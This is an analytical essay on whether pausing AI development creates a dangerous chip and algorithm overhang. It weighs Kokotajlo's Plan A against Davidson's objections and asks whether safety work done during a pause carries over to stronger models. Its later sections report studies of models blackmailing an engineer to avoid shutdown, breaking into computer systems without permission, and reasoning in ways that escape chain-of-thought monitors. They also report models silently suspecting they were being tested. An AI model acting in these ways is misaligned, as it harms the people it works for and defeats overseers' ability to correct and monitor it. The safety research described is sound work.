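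Suppose an intelligence explosion takes a year. If a country starts one in secret and its rivals find out after a month, they still have eleven months to threaten it, retaliate or catch up. If the explosion takes a week, the country may have superintelligence before its rivals have agreed on what is happening, and perhaps enough of an advantage to dominate them permanently. Cheating is then much more tempting, even for a government that would rather nobody cheated.

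The number of possible cheats also grows, because in the 2030s more and more companies and countries would have enough chips and good enough software to start a very fast explosion. For example, if each had a 1% chance of breaking the deal in a given year, the chance that at least one would break it is about 2% with two of them and about 18% with twenty.

Plan A calls for several companies in several countries to reach the frontier, so that no single company or government can abuse a monopoly on advanced AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a six-month lead is not enough to let anyone take over the world as long as nobody can start an intelligence explosion. That seems right while the deal holds, but after a breakdown the same policy would leave more well-equipped competitors in the race.

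Kokotajlo argues that people who worry about cheating with hidden chips should be even more frightened of having no deal. If a small secret project could reach superintelligence quickly, the huge data centres that companies run today could do it much faster. If progress depends heavily on computing power, a small project can't get far. With the sixfold estimate, a project with 1% of the world's chips would progress 36 times more slowly than one with all of them. With the threefold estimate, it would be only nine times slower.

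The higher estimates make a breakdown look dangerous, but they also make hidden chips look nearly useless. The lower estimates make a breakdown look less dangerous and hidden chips more useful. It would be inconsistent to use a high estimate to show that secret projects are harmless and a low one to show that dry tinder is harmless. The danger Davidson describes comes mainly from the large data centres that everyone knows about, and finding hidden chips doesn't help with those.

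### Destroying the data centres

Plan A responds that if the deal breaks down, the two powers would destroy the data centres that companies have built since it began, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Everyone would return to roughly the number of chips they had at the start, so any race that followed would go about as fast as it would have without the deal, apart from the effect of whatever people had learned about algorithms in the meantime.

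Two ways to make this possible have been suggested. New chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Or each power could build its new data centres within the other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. In a crisis China could try to seize the sites in Mongolia, but Kokotajlo expects the Americans there would wreck their own chips first. He would use both methods, since some politicians distrust technical devices and others would hate to build data centres abroad.

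Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could go ahead without this fail-safe but would be riskier. If the deal broke down and each side feared that the other was about to build superintelligence, they might well fire missiles at each other's data centres. If those data centres were near Washington or Beijing, the strikes could start a world war. Destroying chips in Mongolia, or switching them off remotely, would do enormous economic damage but should kill far fewer people.

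Davidson sees three problems with this, and the first is detection. If an explosion takes two weeks or less, a breach that goes unnoticed for several days may be nearly complete by the time anyone responds. Even if the other side then destroys the data centres, the cheating side may have learned enough to win the race to rebuild. Davidson thinks breaches would be very hard to detect reliably if a determined government were trying to hide them, especially with help from millions of expert-level AIs. He suggests giving AIs everywhere safeguards that stop them from looking for weaknesses in the monitoring.

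Kokotajlo replies that research data centres would publish their activity continuously. If inspectors came only once a month, a company could, on Davidson's figures, start and finish an intelligence explosion between visits. If the records are public, rival companies, scientists and foreign governments can raise the alarm as soon as they see something suspicious. This would make detection much faster, provided the records are accurate. But Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that full publication is probably the part of Plan A least likely to happen, and some of his co-authors thought that ordinary audits might be enough. Davidson's objection is much harder to answer if ordinary audits are used instead.

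Davidson's second worry is how quickly a country could act once it had detected a breach. A government that planned to break the deal could prepare to delay or resist the response. Davidson would therefore forbid the United States to keep any military forces in or near the countries where its data centres are, and would apply the same rule to everyone else. Enforcement would be harder with more powers involved. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, neither the United States nor China could destroy all of them alone. Each would have to trust the other to destroy the rest, and China and Europe could agree to break the deal together.

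Davidson worries most that a country might be able to destroy the data centres and choose not to. The name comes from mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would start a nuclear war because the other would strike back. The same logic works against Plan A, because the United States wouldn't destroy China's data centres if China would then destroy American ones. Plan A needs each side to believe that the other would go through with it.

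Carrying out the threat would have a huge and rising economic cost. Destroying data centres alone would not be enough, because a country that still had its chip factories could soon build more data centres, and one with billions of robots could soon build more factories. The rival would therefore have to be able to destroy the factories and robots too, which by the late 2030s would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

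Retaliation might also worsen China's position in the race. Under Plan A, by Forethought's account, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%. Countries would also keep chips in storage, safe from destruction, in proportion to what they had before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China 8%. If both sides destroyed all the chips not in storage, China would go from more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much. Since this would improve the United States' relative position, an American threat to retaliate would probably be more believable than a Chinese one.

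Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, asked him several times whether countries would be willing to destroy data centres. He agreed that the losses would be enormous but said that they ought to be. If countries had little to lose by destroying data centres, he argued, they might do it over a tariff. Because they would lose so much, they would do it only to stop something even worse, such as a rival about to build a superintelligence that could conquer them. They would deal with lesser threats by ordinary diplomacy. For example, he said, a Chinese company working on AIs that learn on the job might frighten the Americans enough to impose tariffs but not enough to destroy anything.

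Rodriguez asked what would happen if the countries decided that stopping the explosion would do too much damage, and let it go ahead. Kokotajlo accepted that this could happen, and imagined a new American president who is keen on AI, after a few years in which alignment research has gone fairly well. Some companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are doubtful, but they do nothing because they think it will probably turn out all right and don't want to wreck the world economy over a danger that may not exist. Kokotajlo argued that even this would be much better than the present course, because people would have had several years to study the problem and the other governments would have stepped in if they had thought the danger was very high.

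The last part of this reply is its weakest. Governments may hold back because they have correctly judged the danger to be small, but they may also hold back because they have misjudged it or can't agree in time. Davidson thinks even a few days of hesitation could be fatal. Kokotajlo calls bad decisions by regulators the authors' number one concern, and says it comes with any plan that ends in superintelligence.

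The threat is probably most believable when relations have already collapsed, for instance in a war over Taiwan, because each side would then expect the worst of the other. It is least believable when a friendly or confident government openly abandons the deal. The AI Futures Project has seen something like the second case in its tabletop exercises, where people play the leaders of governments and companies. Out of about 100 games, ten or so have begun with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A, and those have gone better on average. But in one of them, the players limited how much computing power companies used for AI development without being able to see what the companies used it for. After several years they had made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then lifted the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took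 over. Kokotajlo thinks this sort of thing has happened about twice. Ten games are too few to show how likely it is.

To prevent hesitation, Davidson himself proposes handing the decision to AI as the stock of chips grows. Highly reliable AI systems would destroy the data centres if they detected a breach, without waiting for human approval, so a cheat could no longer count on politicians to hesitate. But a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy, and governments would have to trust AI with that decision while still unsure whether they could align it.

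### How much the added speed matters

The dispute also depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson concedes that dry tinder matters little to anyone who thinks AI would almost certainly cause a catastrophe without one. He is more concerned about a world in which the risk without a deal is only 10% because there are too few chips for an intelligence explosion. In that world, the chips built under Plan A would make an explosion possible.

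The authors' 48% estimate overstates the chance of a sudden collapse, because it also covers deals that are only seriously impaired. Suppose we use it as that chance anyway, and assume that Plan A is perfectly safe as long as it holds. For someone who puts the default risk at 10%, the plan then reduces the overall risk only if the chance of catastrophe after a collapse is below about 21%. For someone who puts the default risk at 60%, the plan is better even if a collapse always ends in catastrophe, and it would still be better if it carried a risk of up to about 23% while it holds.

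Kokotajlo is much closer to the second position. He thinks that under present conditions people are more likely than not to lose control of AI, and 80,000 Hours reports that he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A. So he could accept all of Davidson's figures and still prefer his plan to a race. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy has much more reason to object to the build-up.

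Davidson also worries about who would win a race after a collapse. Plan A would let China nearly catch up with the United States in computing power, and publication would let it catch up in algorithms. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be in a far stronger position than it is today, and Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. Kokotajlo replies that the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout the plan. On the figures above it does, but the lead shrinks from tenfold to less than twofold.

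Even so, Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall, and thinks it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance. He leans towards limiting chips first and letting software advance slowly, since governments can build more chips later but will hate to destroy ones they already have. The AI Futures Project lists a similar version of the plan as worth working out, and says it might be easier to enforce. Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with it.

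## The case that catch-up would be slow and incomplete

Davidson and Kokotajlo both assume that developers would quickly put the extra chips to work once a deal broke down. Sceptics of the overhang argument expect this to take years, and expect fewer chips to build up during a pause than current growth rates suggest.

The LessWrong essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* makes this case most fully. It starts by treating the delay to AI as the main effect of a pause and a surge afterwards as a side effect. Side effects are sometimes bigger than main effects, but the essayist's rule of thumb is to assume they aren't until somebody has looked at the details.

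### How fast a surge must be to cost time

Many people who worry about overhang think the most useful safety research will happen in the last few years before superintelligence, when researchers can study models close to it. The essayist accepts this for the sake of argument and asks how much of that time a surge would take away. Suppose that without a pause, AI would take two years to go from the first dangerous systems to superintelligence. If it took only six months after a pause, researchers would lose eighteen months with the strongest models, but if it still took two years, they would lose none, however large the overhang.

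People who hold this view usually expect the normal climb to take perhaps a couple of years anyway. So in their view, a surge would make things much worse only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most, which the essayist thinks is unlikely.

This counts every month as equally valuable, which is probably wrong. Going from five years to four would hardly matter, but going from sixteen months to one might leave no time to notice and fix a serious problem.

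### Whether the inputs would keep growing

A three-year pause would lead to three years' worth of catch-up only if the inputs to AI progress kept growing during the pause. Those inputs include chips, algorithms, good software tools and experienced teams in one place. The LessWrong essay argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly all of them. Companies would spend less on chip design, chip factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. The essay says a sharp jump at the end would be much less surprising if the pause held back only one input while the others kept growing.

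Readers of the essay replied that chips would still have buyers during a pause, because Nvidia also sells graphics cards for video games and people would keep using existing AI models, probably more each year. Existing commitments would also keep research on new chips going for a few years. One reader thought a pause would deter people from joining the field only if it lasted at least five years and everyone expected it to continue. Another guessed that capping only training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem, since most other research would continue. Developers could also use the pause to build better agents from existing models.

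The essayist took the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence against a jump, reasoning that if chip makers invested cautiously during a boom, they would be even more cautious after losing their largest customers. One reader instead blamed the shortage on Nvidia's near-monopoly, since a monopolist can raise its profits by producing less.

Another shortage, in 2026, mostly supports the readers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes it to AI agents, which may work for hours on a single request. That demand comes from running models, not from training them. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips had been falling but began to rise sharply in the spring. In September, Martin's *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (2026) reported that Nvidia expected supply to fall roughly $100 billion short of demand the next year. With a gap that size,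 developers could cancel many orders for training chips before Nvidia had to make fewer.

But demand can also weaken quickly. By late November there was a surplus of servers to rent, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips fell 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The report attributes the fall to new US export controls, which left too many chips in the American market, and to expensive finance and slow construction, which reduced demand from AI companies. If rents keep falling, data-centre companies may order fewer chips.

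This episode supports both sides. An export rule helped move the market within weeks, so a ban on training better models might well reduce investment in chips. But the chips that companies couldn't export still existed, and anyone in the United States could rent them more cheaply.

The length of the pause probably matters most here. For a year or two, customers would keep finding new uses for the models they had. That is much less likely over ten years, because a good deal of the recent growth in demand came from models that could do things earlier ones couldn't.

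### Work that has to happen in order

Developers can't do everything at once, even with plenty of money. The essayist expects many steps to depend on earlier ones, so that using up large parts of an overhang might take nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one.

Computing power is the clearest example. Epoch AI estimates how long a developer has to wait for it at different levels of investment.

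| What the developer has to do | Investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

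Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait for a project. Epoch AI expects this to delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips from around 2030 to around 2035. Investors also prefer to increase their spending tenfold at a time and see what each stage earns before committing to the next. At a year per tenfold increase, a developer that had to build all of the 125-fold increase in the earlier three-year example would wait about two years longer than for a project of today's size, so its catch-up would hardly be a surge.

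Actual building times vary a lot. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over one year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (updated November 2026) reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The main exception is Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 chips that Elon Musk's xAI completed in 122 days.

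Stockpiled chips are not much use without electricity. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reported in October that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment every month, although some of its sites had no power for it. 龙's *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, which describes the same internal documents, adds that Amazon was so short of plumbers and electricians in West Texas that it had to pay for housing where builders could live for two or three years. A developer with a warehouse full of chips at the end of a pause could switch them on within days only if it had also prepared sites with enough power to run them.

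These delays apply only to what the pause has stopped companies from building. Under a cap on training runs, companies could keep building data centres for their customers, then switch some of those chips to training when the cap collapsed. Epoch AI itself points out that developers can increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their total computing power, which grows only 2.2-fold a year. This shift could multiply training compute by roughly two to five without any new construction. After several years under a cap, nearly all of a developer's chips might be serving customers, and the possible increase would then be larger.

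Those chips may not be in the right places. In November SpaceX, which now owns xAI, cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Cailian Press reported Musk as saying that the price of large training clusters was still rising. The prices moved in opposite directions, which suggests that small clusters are not a good substitute for large ones. After the pause collapses, a developer might therefore have enough chips for a huge training run but have them spread over too many sites.

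### What developers learn by building

A cap keeps developers from getting the practice that makes very large training runs go well. It also interrupts the cycle in which AI progress funds and speeds up further progress. Stein-Perlman's essay for AI Impacts adds that better models help a developer hire and keep good researchers. They also produce useful data, partly through conversations with users.

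Existing models would still do some of this during a pause, but the better models that nobody had trained could not contribute, and each gain would have helped produce the next. A pause would also have an effect in the other direction, because it would delay the release of frightening new models that might turn the public or governments against AI.

According to Second Thoughts, OpenAI and Anthropic benefited from this kind of cycle well before AI could do much research. Their early success brought investment, customers and talented staff, which brought more success. xAI built two huge data centres in record time, but by the spring of 2026 it was so far behind that it couldn't use the first and was handing it over to Anthropic. So having the chips is not enough. But xAI's chips ended up with a company that knew how to use them, and the same might happen fairly quickly after a collapse if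 the experienced teams had stayed together.

The AI boom is an example of developers using up an overhang. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, a vast amount of text was digital, and most office work had moved onto computers. Second Thoughts reports that the world's computing capacity for AI has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, though it also says that capacity doubles every seven months, which would make the increase only about 170-fold. Either increase is enormous, but it took more than four years, and developers are still running into new shortages, most recently of memory chips. A pause would probably leave an overhang that was easier to use, because data centres and specialised chips would already exist.

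Data could also hold developers up. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. A cap on training wouldn't prevent companies from collecting these records during a pause, so this obstacle might be smaller afterward.

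### Whether better algorithms need bigger training runs

Estimates of algorithmic overhang depend on researchers continuing to find better methods during a pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to doubt that they would. It reconstructs a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data, both of which help more as training runs get bigger. At the scale of a small experiment, about 10¹⁶ operations, the whole gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than the gain from better hardware over a decade.

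Much of what looked like steady invention therefore came from a couple of inventions that became more valuable as developers trained bigger models. If governments had frozen the size of training runs, most of those gains would have stopped growing. Researchers might also overlook new methods of this kind because they can look ordinary in a small run.

Small experiments can also make an idea look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A team coming out of a long pause would need time and chips to find out which of its ideas work at large scale.

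For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models with the published methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. But Patel and Han think the designs mattered mainly because they made large runs possible. As runs get bigger, the calculations can become unstable, memory can run out, and training can become impractically slow. Under a cap, engineers would have little chance to discover the problems of this kind that arise in much larger runs. They could still improve the data, because most of the gains in the experiment came from better ways of filtering web pages, which researchers can test in small runs.

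The best evidence against the sceptics is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Matthew Barnett who took part in the 2023 debate). It adds up the computing power used in the experiments behind each of 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more computing power than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed hardly any operations. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and GPT-4's training run was 500,000 times larger.

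These two studies are compatible. Inventing the transformer took little compute, but getting its full benefit took enormous training runs. A cap at GPT-4's level would therefore do more to stop developers from benefiting from new methods than to stop researchers from finding them. This weakens the case for a small algorithmic overhang, because developers would get the benefit with their first large training run after a collapse.

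Peter Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scales, so they understate the computing power that researchers used. The computing power needed for an innovation is also rising about 2.5-fold a year. By 2028 the median innovation (leaving out those that need hardly any) would take about 10²⁴ operations, and on the same trend it would in about 2031 pass the 2 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4. So a cap at that level might hinder research considerably in the 2030s, unless researchers responded by looking for methods that take less computing power to test.

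Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple mathematical model of how far progress depends on computing power. They measure AI by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that it can complete half the time. The time horizon depends on *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve according to the rule

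d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where *E* is the computing power that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that rate. The time horizon then grows in proportion to computing power. If growth in computing power halves, so does growth in the time horizon. If it stops, progress gradually slows towards nothing.

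That supports the sceptics while the pause lasts, but the same equations support them less once it collapses. Suppose the chips exist, and computing power for training and experiments jumps at once to where it would have been without a pause. *C* has then caught up completely. *A* is still behind, but the ideas researchers missed are easier to find than the ones they would otherwise have been working on, and they now have plenty of chips to help find them. Under the equations, the shortfall in *A* shrinks at the rate at which the model settles into steady growth, a process with a half-life on the order of months, according to the paper. If developers instead have to build up computing power from its pre-pause level at the pre-pause rate, everything arrives later by roughly the length of the pause.

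How far developers catch up in this model thus depends mainly on whether chips are available. The model leaves out much of what concerns sceptics, such as the time it takes to train an AI system. It also assumes that computing power is the only limit on research, which rules out an intelligence explosion in which AI researchers improve the software without more chips.

### What happens if computing power stops growing

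*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a much more detailed forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. One of its milestones is the automated coder, which the project defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The table below comes from runs of the model that use Kokotajlo's settings and hold computing power for training and experiments constant from a certain date. The last column is the sum of the first two results.

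| Computing power stops growing | Automated coder | Time from there to superintelligence | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years | 2031 |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | More than 5 years | 2044 or later |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years | About 2035 |

A freeze that starts in 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years, but one that starts in 2029 delays it by only about one. A freeze stops developers from getting more chips but lets them keep the ones they have, so a later freeze leaves them with more. Computing power for experiments is growing about threefold a year, and the project expects that to slow to twofold by 2030, so by 2029 developers would have perhaps six to nine times as much as in 2027. They would also have less work left, since without a freeze the automated coder would be more than three years away at the start of 2027 but only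 a little over one year away at the start of 2029.

The effect of a freeze also takes years to build up. Researchers keep the chips they already have and lose only the growth that would have followed, and this loss increases every year. About 70% of the growth in research effort comes from extra computing power for experiments, and the rest comes from extra staff. Software progress therefore eventually falls to about 30% of its normal rate, but it averages about half the normal rate over the first twelve years. Training runs also stop growing, which roughly halves overall progress again. Together, these two effects make progress about four times slower after a freeze in 2027. After a freeze in 2029, AI takes over coding before most of the loss has built up.

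These calculations assume that ten times as much computing power for experiments makes research about 2.5 times more productive. The figures in the dispute over Plan A were all higher, ranging from 3 to 8. With a higher figure, a freeze would slow research more, and a sudden return of the missing chips would speed it up more.

The dates are very uncertain. The evaluation group METR, in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), points out that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and that changing just one can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year shift is more than twice the delay from the 2027 freeze. Three months after the model came out, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If that is right, the start of 2027 is only about a year and a half before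 the milestone, and a freeze then might cause a delay closer to one year than to nine.

Both freezes are permanent, so the runs don't show what happens when a pause collapses. The outcome would depend on whether factories had kept making AI chips during the pause. If they had, and the rules had only kept developers from using the chips, a collapse could release several years of growth at once.

The 2029 freeze would be especially dangerous if it collapsed with a stock of unused chips. If that happened in 2032, AI would already have been doing the coding for about a year, and only a shortage of computing power would be keeping superintelligence about three years away. If computing power had doubled every year, developers would suddenly have about eight times as much. They would also have AI systems able to do much of the software work that sceptics expect to slow a catch-up.

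## The case that safety work and institutions built during the pause offset the jump

Some defenders of a pause accept that catch-up could be fast, but argue that the world would be better prepared for it. Suppose that when the pause collapses, researchers know how to align much stronger models, companies have good tests for dangerous behaviour, and governments have trained inspectors and laws they can apply immediately. AI might then advance faster than it would have without the pause and still do less harm, because developers would otherwise have built the same systems without these preparations.

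Kokotajlo relies partly on this argument when he says that even a failed Plan A would have given people several years to study the problem. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan, researchers use the pause to work on alignment and "come out with something actually trustworthy". Belrose, by contrast, expects the overhang to add more risk than the extra alignment research removes, unless governments carry out the pause almost perfectly.

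Another participant in the 2023 debate said that becoming more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment would not change their view of pausing, because what matters is how much better people would do with a pause than without one. That seems right, but the offset is worth much only if the safety work outlasts the pause, applies to much stronger systems, and is used by developers in a hurry.

### What would outlast the agreement

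Published knowledge is the most durable product of a pause. A country that leaves a treaty keeps what its researchers have learned, and a paper on how to stop a model from deceiving its users stays available whatever governments decide. Trained people also remain, but during a surge companies would tempt many safety researchers into capabilities work with high pay, and inspectors would need new jobs if their agency closed.

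Under Plan A, monitoring devices in each country's data centres would let the other country see what the chips were doing. After a collapse, the devices would still be in place, but the host could unplug them or refuse to pass on the data. Chips that need a regular code from the rival country would be harder to get round, because the host would have to modify or replace them.

Inspection rights and joint oversight bodies would probably disappear with the treaty, since an inspector needs permission to enter a foreign data centre. The inspectors' records would still show the United States where China's chips were when the treaty ended, but they would become less useful as China moved the chips.

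Developers might also abandon safety practices that slow them down, such as keeping a model's reasoning in readable text. A company that thinks a rival is only weeks behind has a strong reason to drop these practices. Even among published methods, those that add little delay are therefore more likely to stay in use after a collapse.

If the two powers did nothing for fifty years and the deal then failed, knowledge would remain, which would help, but the world would also have far more chips than it started with, which would make the situation worse. Astral Codex Ten warns that the world would be "right back where we started" in this scenario, which overlooks both effects.

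### Why the cause of the collapse matters

The event that releases the overhang may also destroy the institutions meant to manage it. No AI pause has collapsed before, so the three collapse scenarios in the table below are guesses.

| Built up during the pause | A rival country breaks the treaty | A government repeals its own rules | Dangerous AI becomes possible on cheap hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
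| Published methods and tests | Remain | Remain | Remain, but many new developers may ignore them |
| Safety researchers | Remain, but have to hurry | Remain | Remain, but few work for the new developers |
| National laws and regulators | Remain, unless the government suspends them in order to race | Mostly disappear | Remain, but cannot find everyone |
| Monitoring hardware | Stays in place, but the rival stops sharing data | Stays in place, but companies may switch it off | Covers only large data centres |
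| Foreign inspectors and joint bodies | Leave or close | Leave that country | Continue, but miss small developers |

A court ruling might do the least damage. If judges strike down a pause on legal grounds, the government may still want one, its inspectors still have their jobs, and lawmakers can pass a replacement. Alarm about a rival does much more damage, because a government that has just decided to race is unlikely to let its own regulator slow it down.

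The staff of a project that secretly breaks the pause can read all the published safety research, but they can't ask outside researchers to check their system. They may also be afraid to report a problem that would delay the project.

Safety work could also help cause the pause to collapse. After several years of good results, voters and politicians may decide that AI is safe enough and repeal the rules. If they are right, the surge does little harm. If the results came only from weak models, the pause would end just as developers began to build stronger systems on which nobody had tried the safety methods.

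### Alignment research before large language models

Belrose's low opinion of early alignment research is based on the years before OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. She says researchers then had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments.

She notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, has since admitted that it failed. She also says that most people now see the computer scientist Stuart Russell's programme on "assistance games", in which an AI has to work out what a person wants while helping them, as largely irrelevant to modern AI. She thinks some of this early work may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas about how AI would behave. She expects that in a pause, too, plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy because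 nobody could run the experiments that would refute them.

Readers disputed some of Belrose's examples. One pointed out that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which she thinks has aged poorly, does discuss AI that learns its values instead of having programmers write them in. She answered that Bostrom had Russell's kind of learning in mind, not anything like today's language models.

A better reply is that early research produced at least one method that everybody now uses. Belrose herself lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer, among the field's great successes. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, three years before GPT-3. So a safety method developed on very weak systems carried over to much stronger ones. But in 2017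 nobody could have known that this idea would work on chatbots and that assistance games would not. Researchers coming out of a long pause might likewise have several promising methods and no way to tell which to trust until they could test them on a stronger model.

The years before 2020 are also a poor comparison for a pause that started now. Researchers would still have every existing model, and they have not yet learned everything they can from them. Belrose's worry becomes more serious as a pause goes on and researchers run out of useful experiments, which might take a few years or much longer.

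### Whether safety work carries over to stronger models

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in tests with fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this and how the company reduced the problem.

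They mainly blame a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chat, which was enough while people mostly used the models for chatting, but not once the models could use software tools to act on their own. Here safety work failed to carry over to more capable systems, and Anthropic discovered the failure only after building them, which is how Belrose says progress in alignment works.

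Attempts to fix the problem are more encouraging for supporters of a pause. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests, which reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also gave good ethical reasons for its choices, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

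A very different set of examples did just as well with one twenty-eighth of the data. In these, Claude advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of many other kinds of bad behaviour. In separate experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later training.

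These methods need few enough resources that a company can use them in the middle of a race. Kutasov and colleagues also ran their experiments on the older or smaller models Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has used the methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, so some safety research on weaker models helps with stronger ones.

But these were steps between neighbouring generations of models, while a collapse might be followed by a 125-fold jump in training compute. The researchers say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and that nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence. They also found that training on cases close to the test can improve the test score without improving the model's behaviour on the broader audit. A developer in a hurry might accept the better score and end up with a dangerous model that the test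 could no longer detect.

Events in the summer of 2026 showed how much was still unsolved. Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another involving Claude Mythos 5. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company puts the incidents down to poor operational security and two alignment problems, which are motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task. It had already described both problems in its published assessments of earlier models. So the researchers had known about these problems in previous models and still had not removed them from the newer ones. (The testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards, so customers would not have been using the models in this state.)

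Monitoring may carry over to stronger models less well than training. Developers now catch a lot of bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, a monitoring system that worked well throughout a pause could miss much of what a stronger model was doing, even if the developer had not changed the design.

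Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the more hopeful May results. The most obvious method in those experiments also generalised poorly, and the researchers found better ones by trying many versions on a model that had the problem. A pause gives researchers time to do this for the problems of existing models, but they can't do it for problems that appear only in stronger ones.

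Some tools carry over as methods that can be applied again to new models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. They train one copy of the model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training on all three models they tried, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to the much stronger Opus 4.6. The descriptions also revealed that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so.

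Each translator starts as a copy of the model it examines, so developers need to train a new one for every new model. The published method would still be available if the pause collapsed, but a company would need time and chips to train a translator before it could inspect its latest system.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might also change during a pause. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work. Lindsey says it now focuses more on work likely to help within about 18 months, partly because that work is needed for current models. In a long pause, researchers would have fewer new models to deal with and could return to slower, more basic research. If that research succeeded, it would probably be more useful after a big jump than tools made for one generation of models.

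In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. On that view, good alignment results during a pause would be rather weak evidence of how the surge would go.

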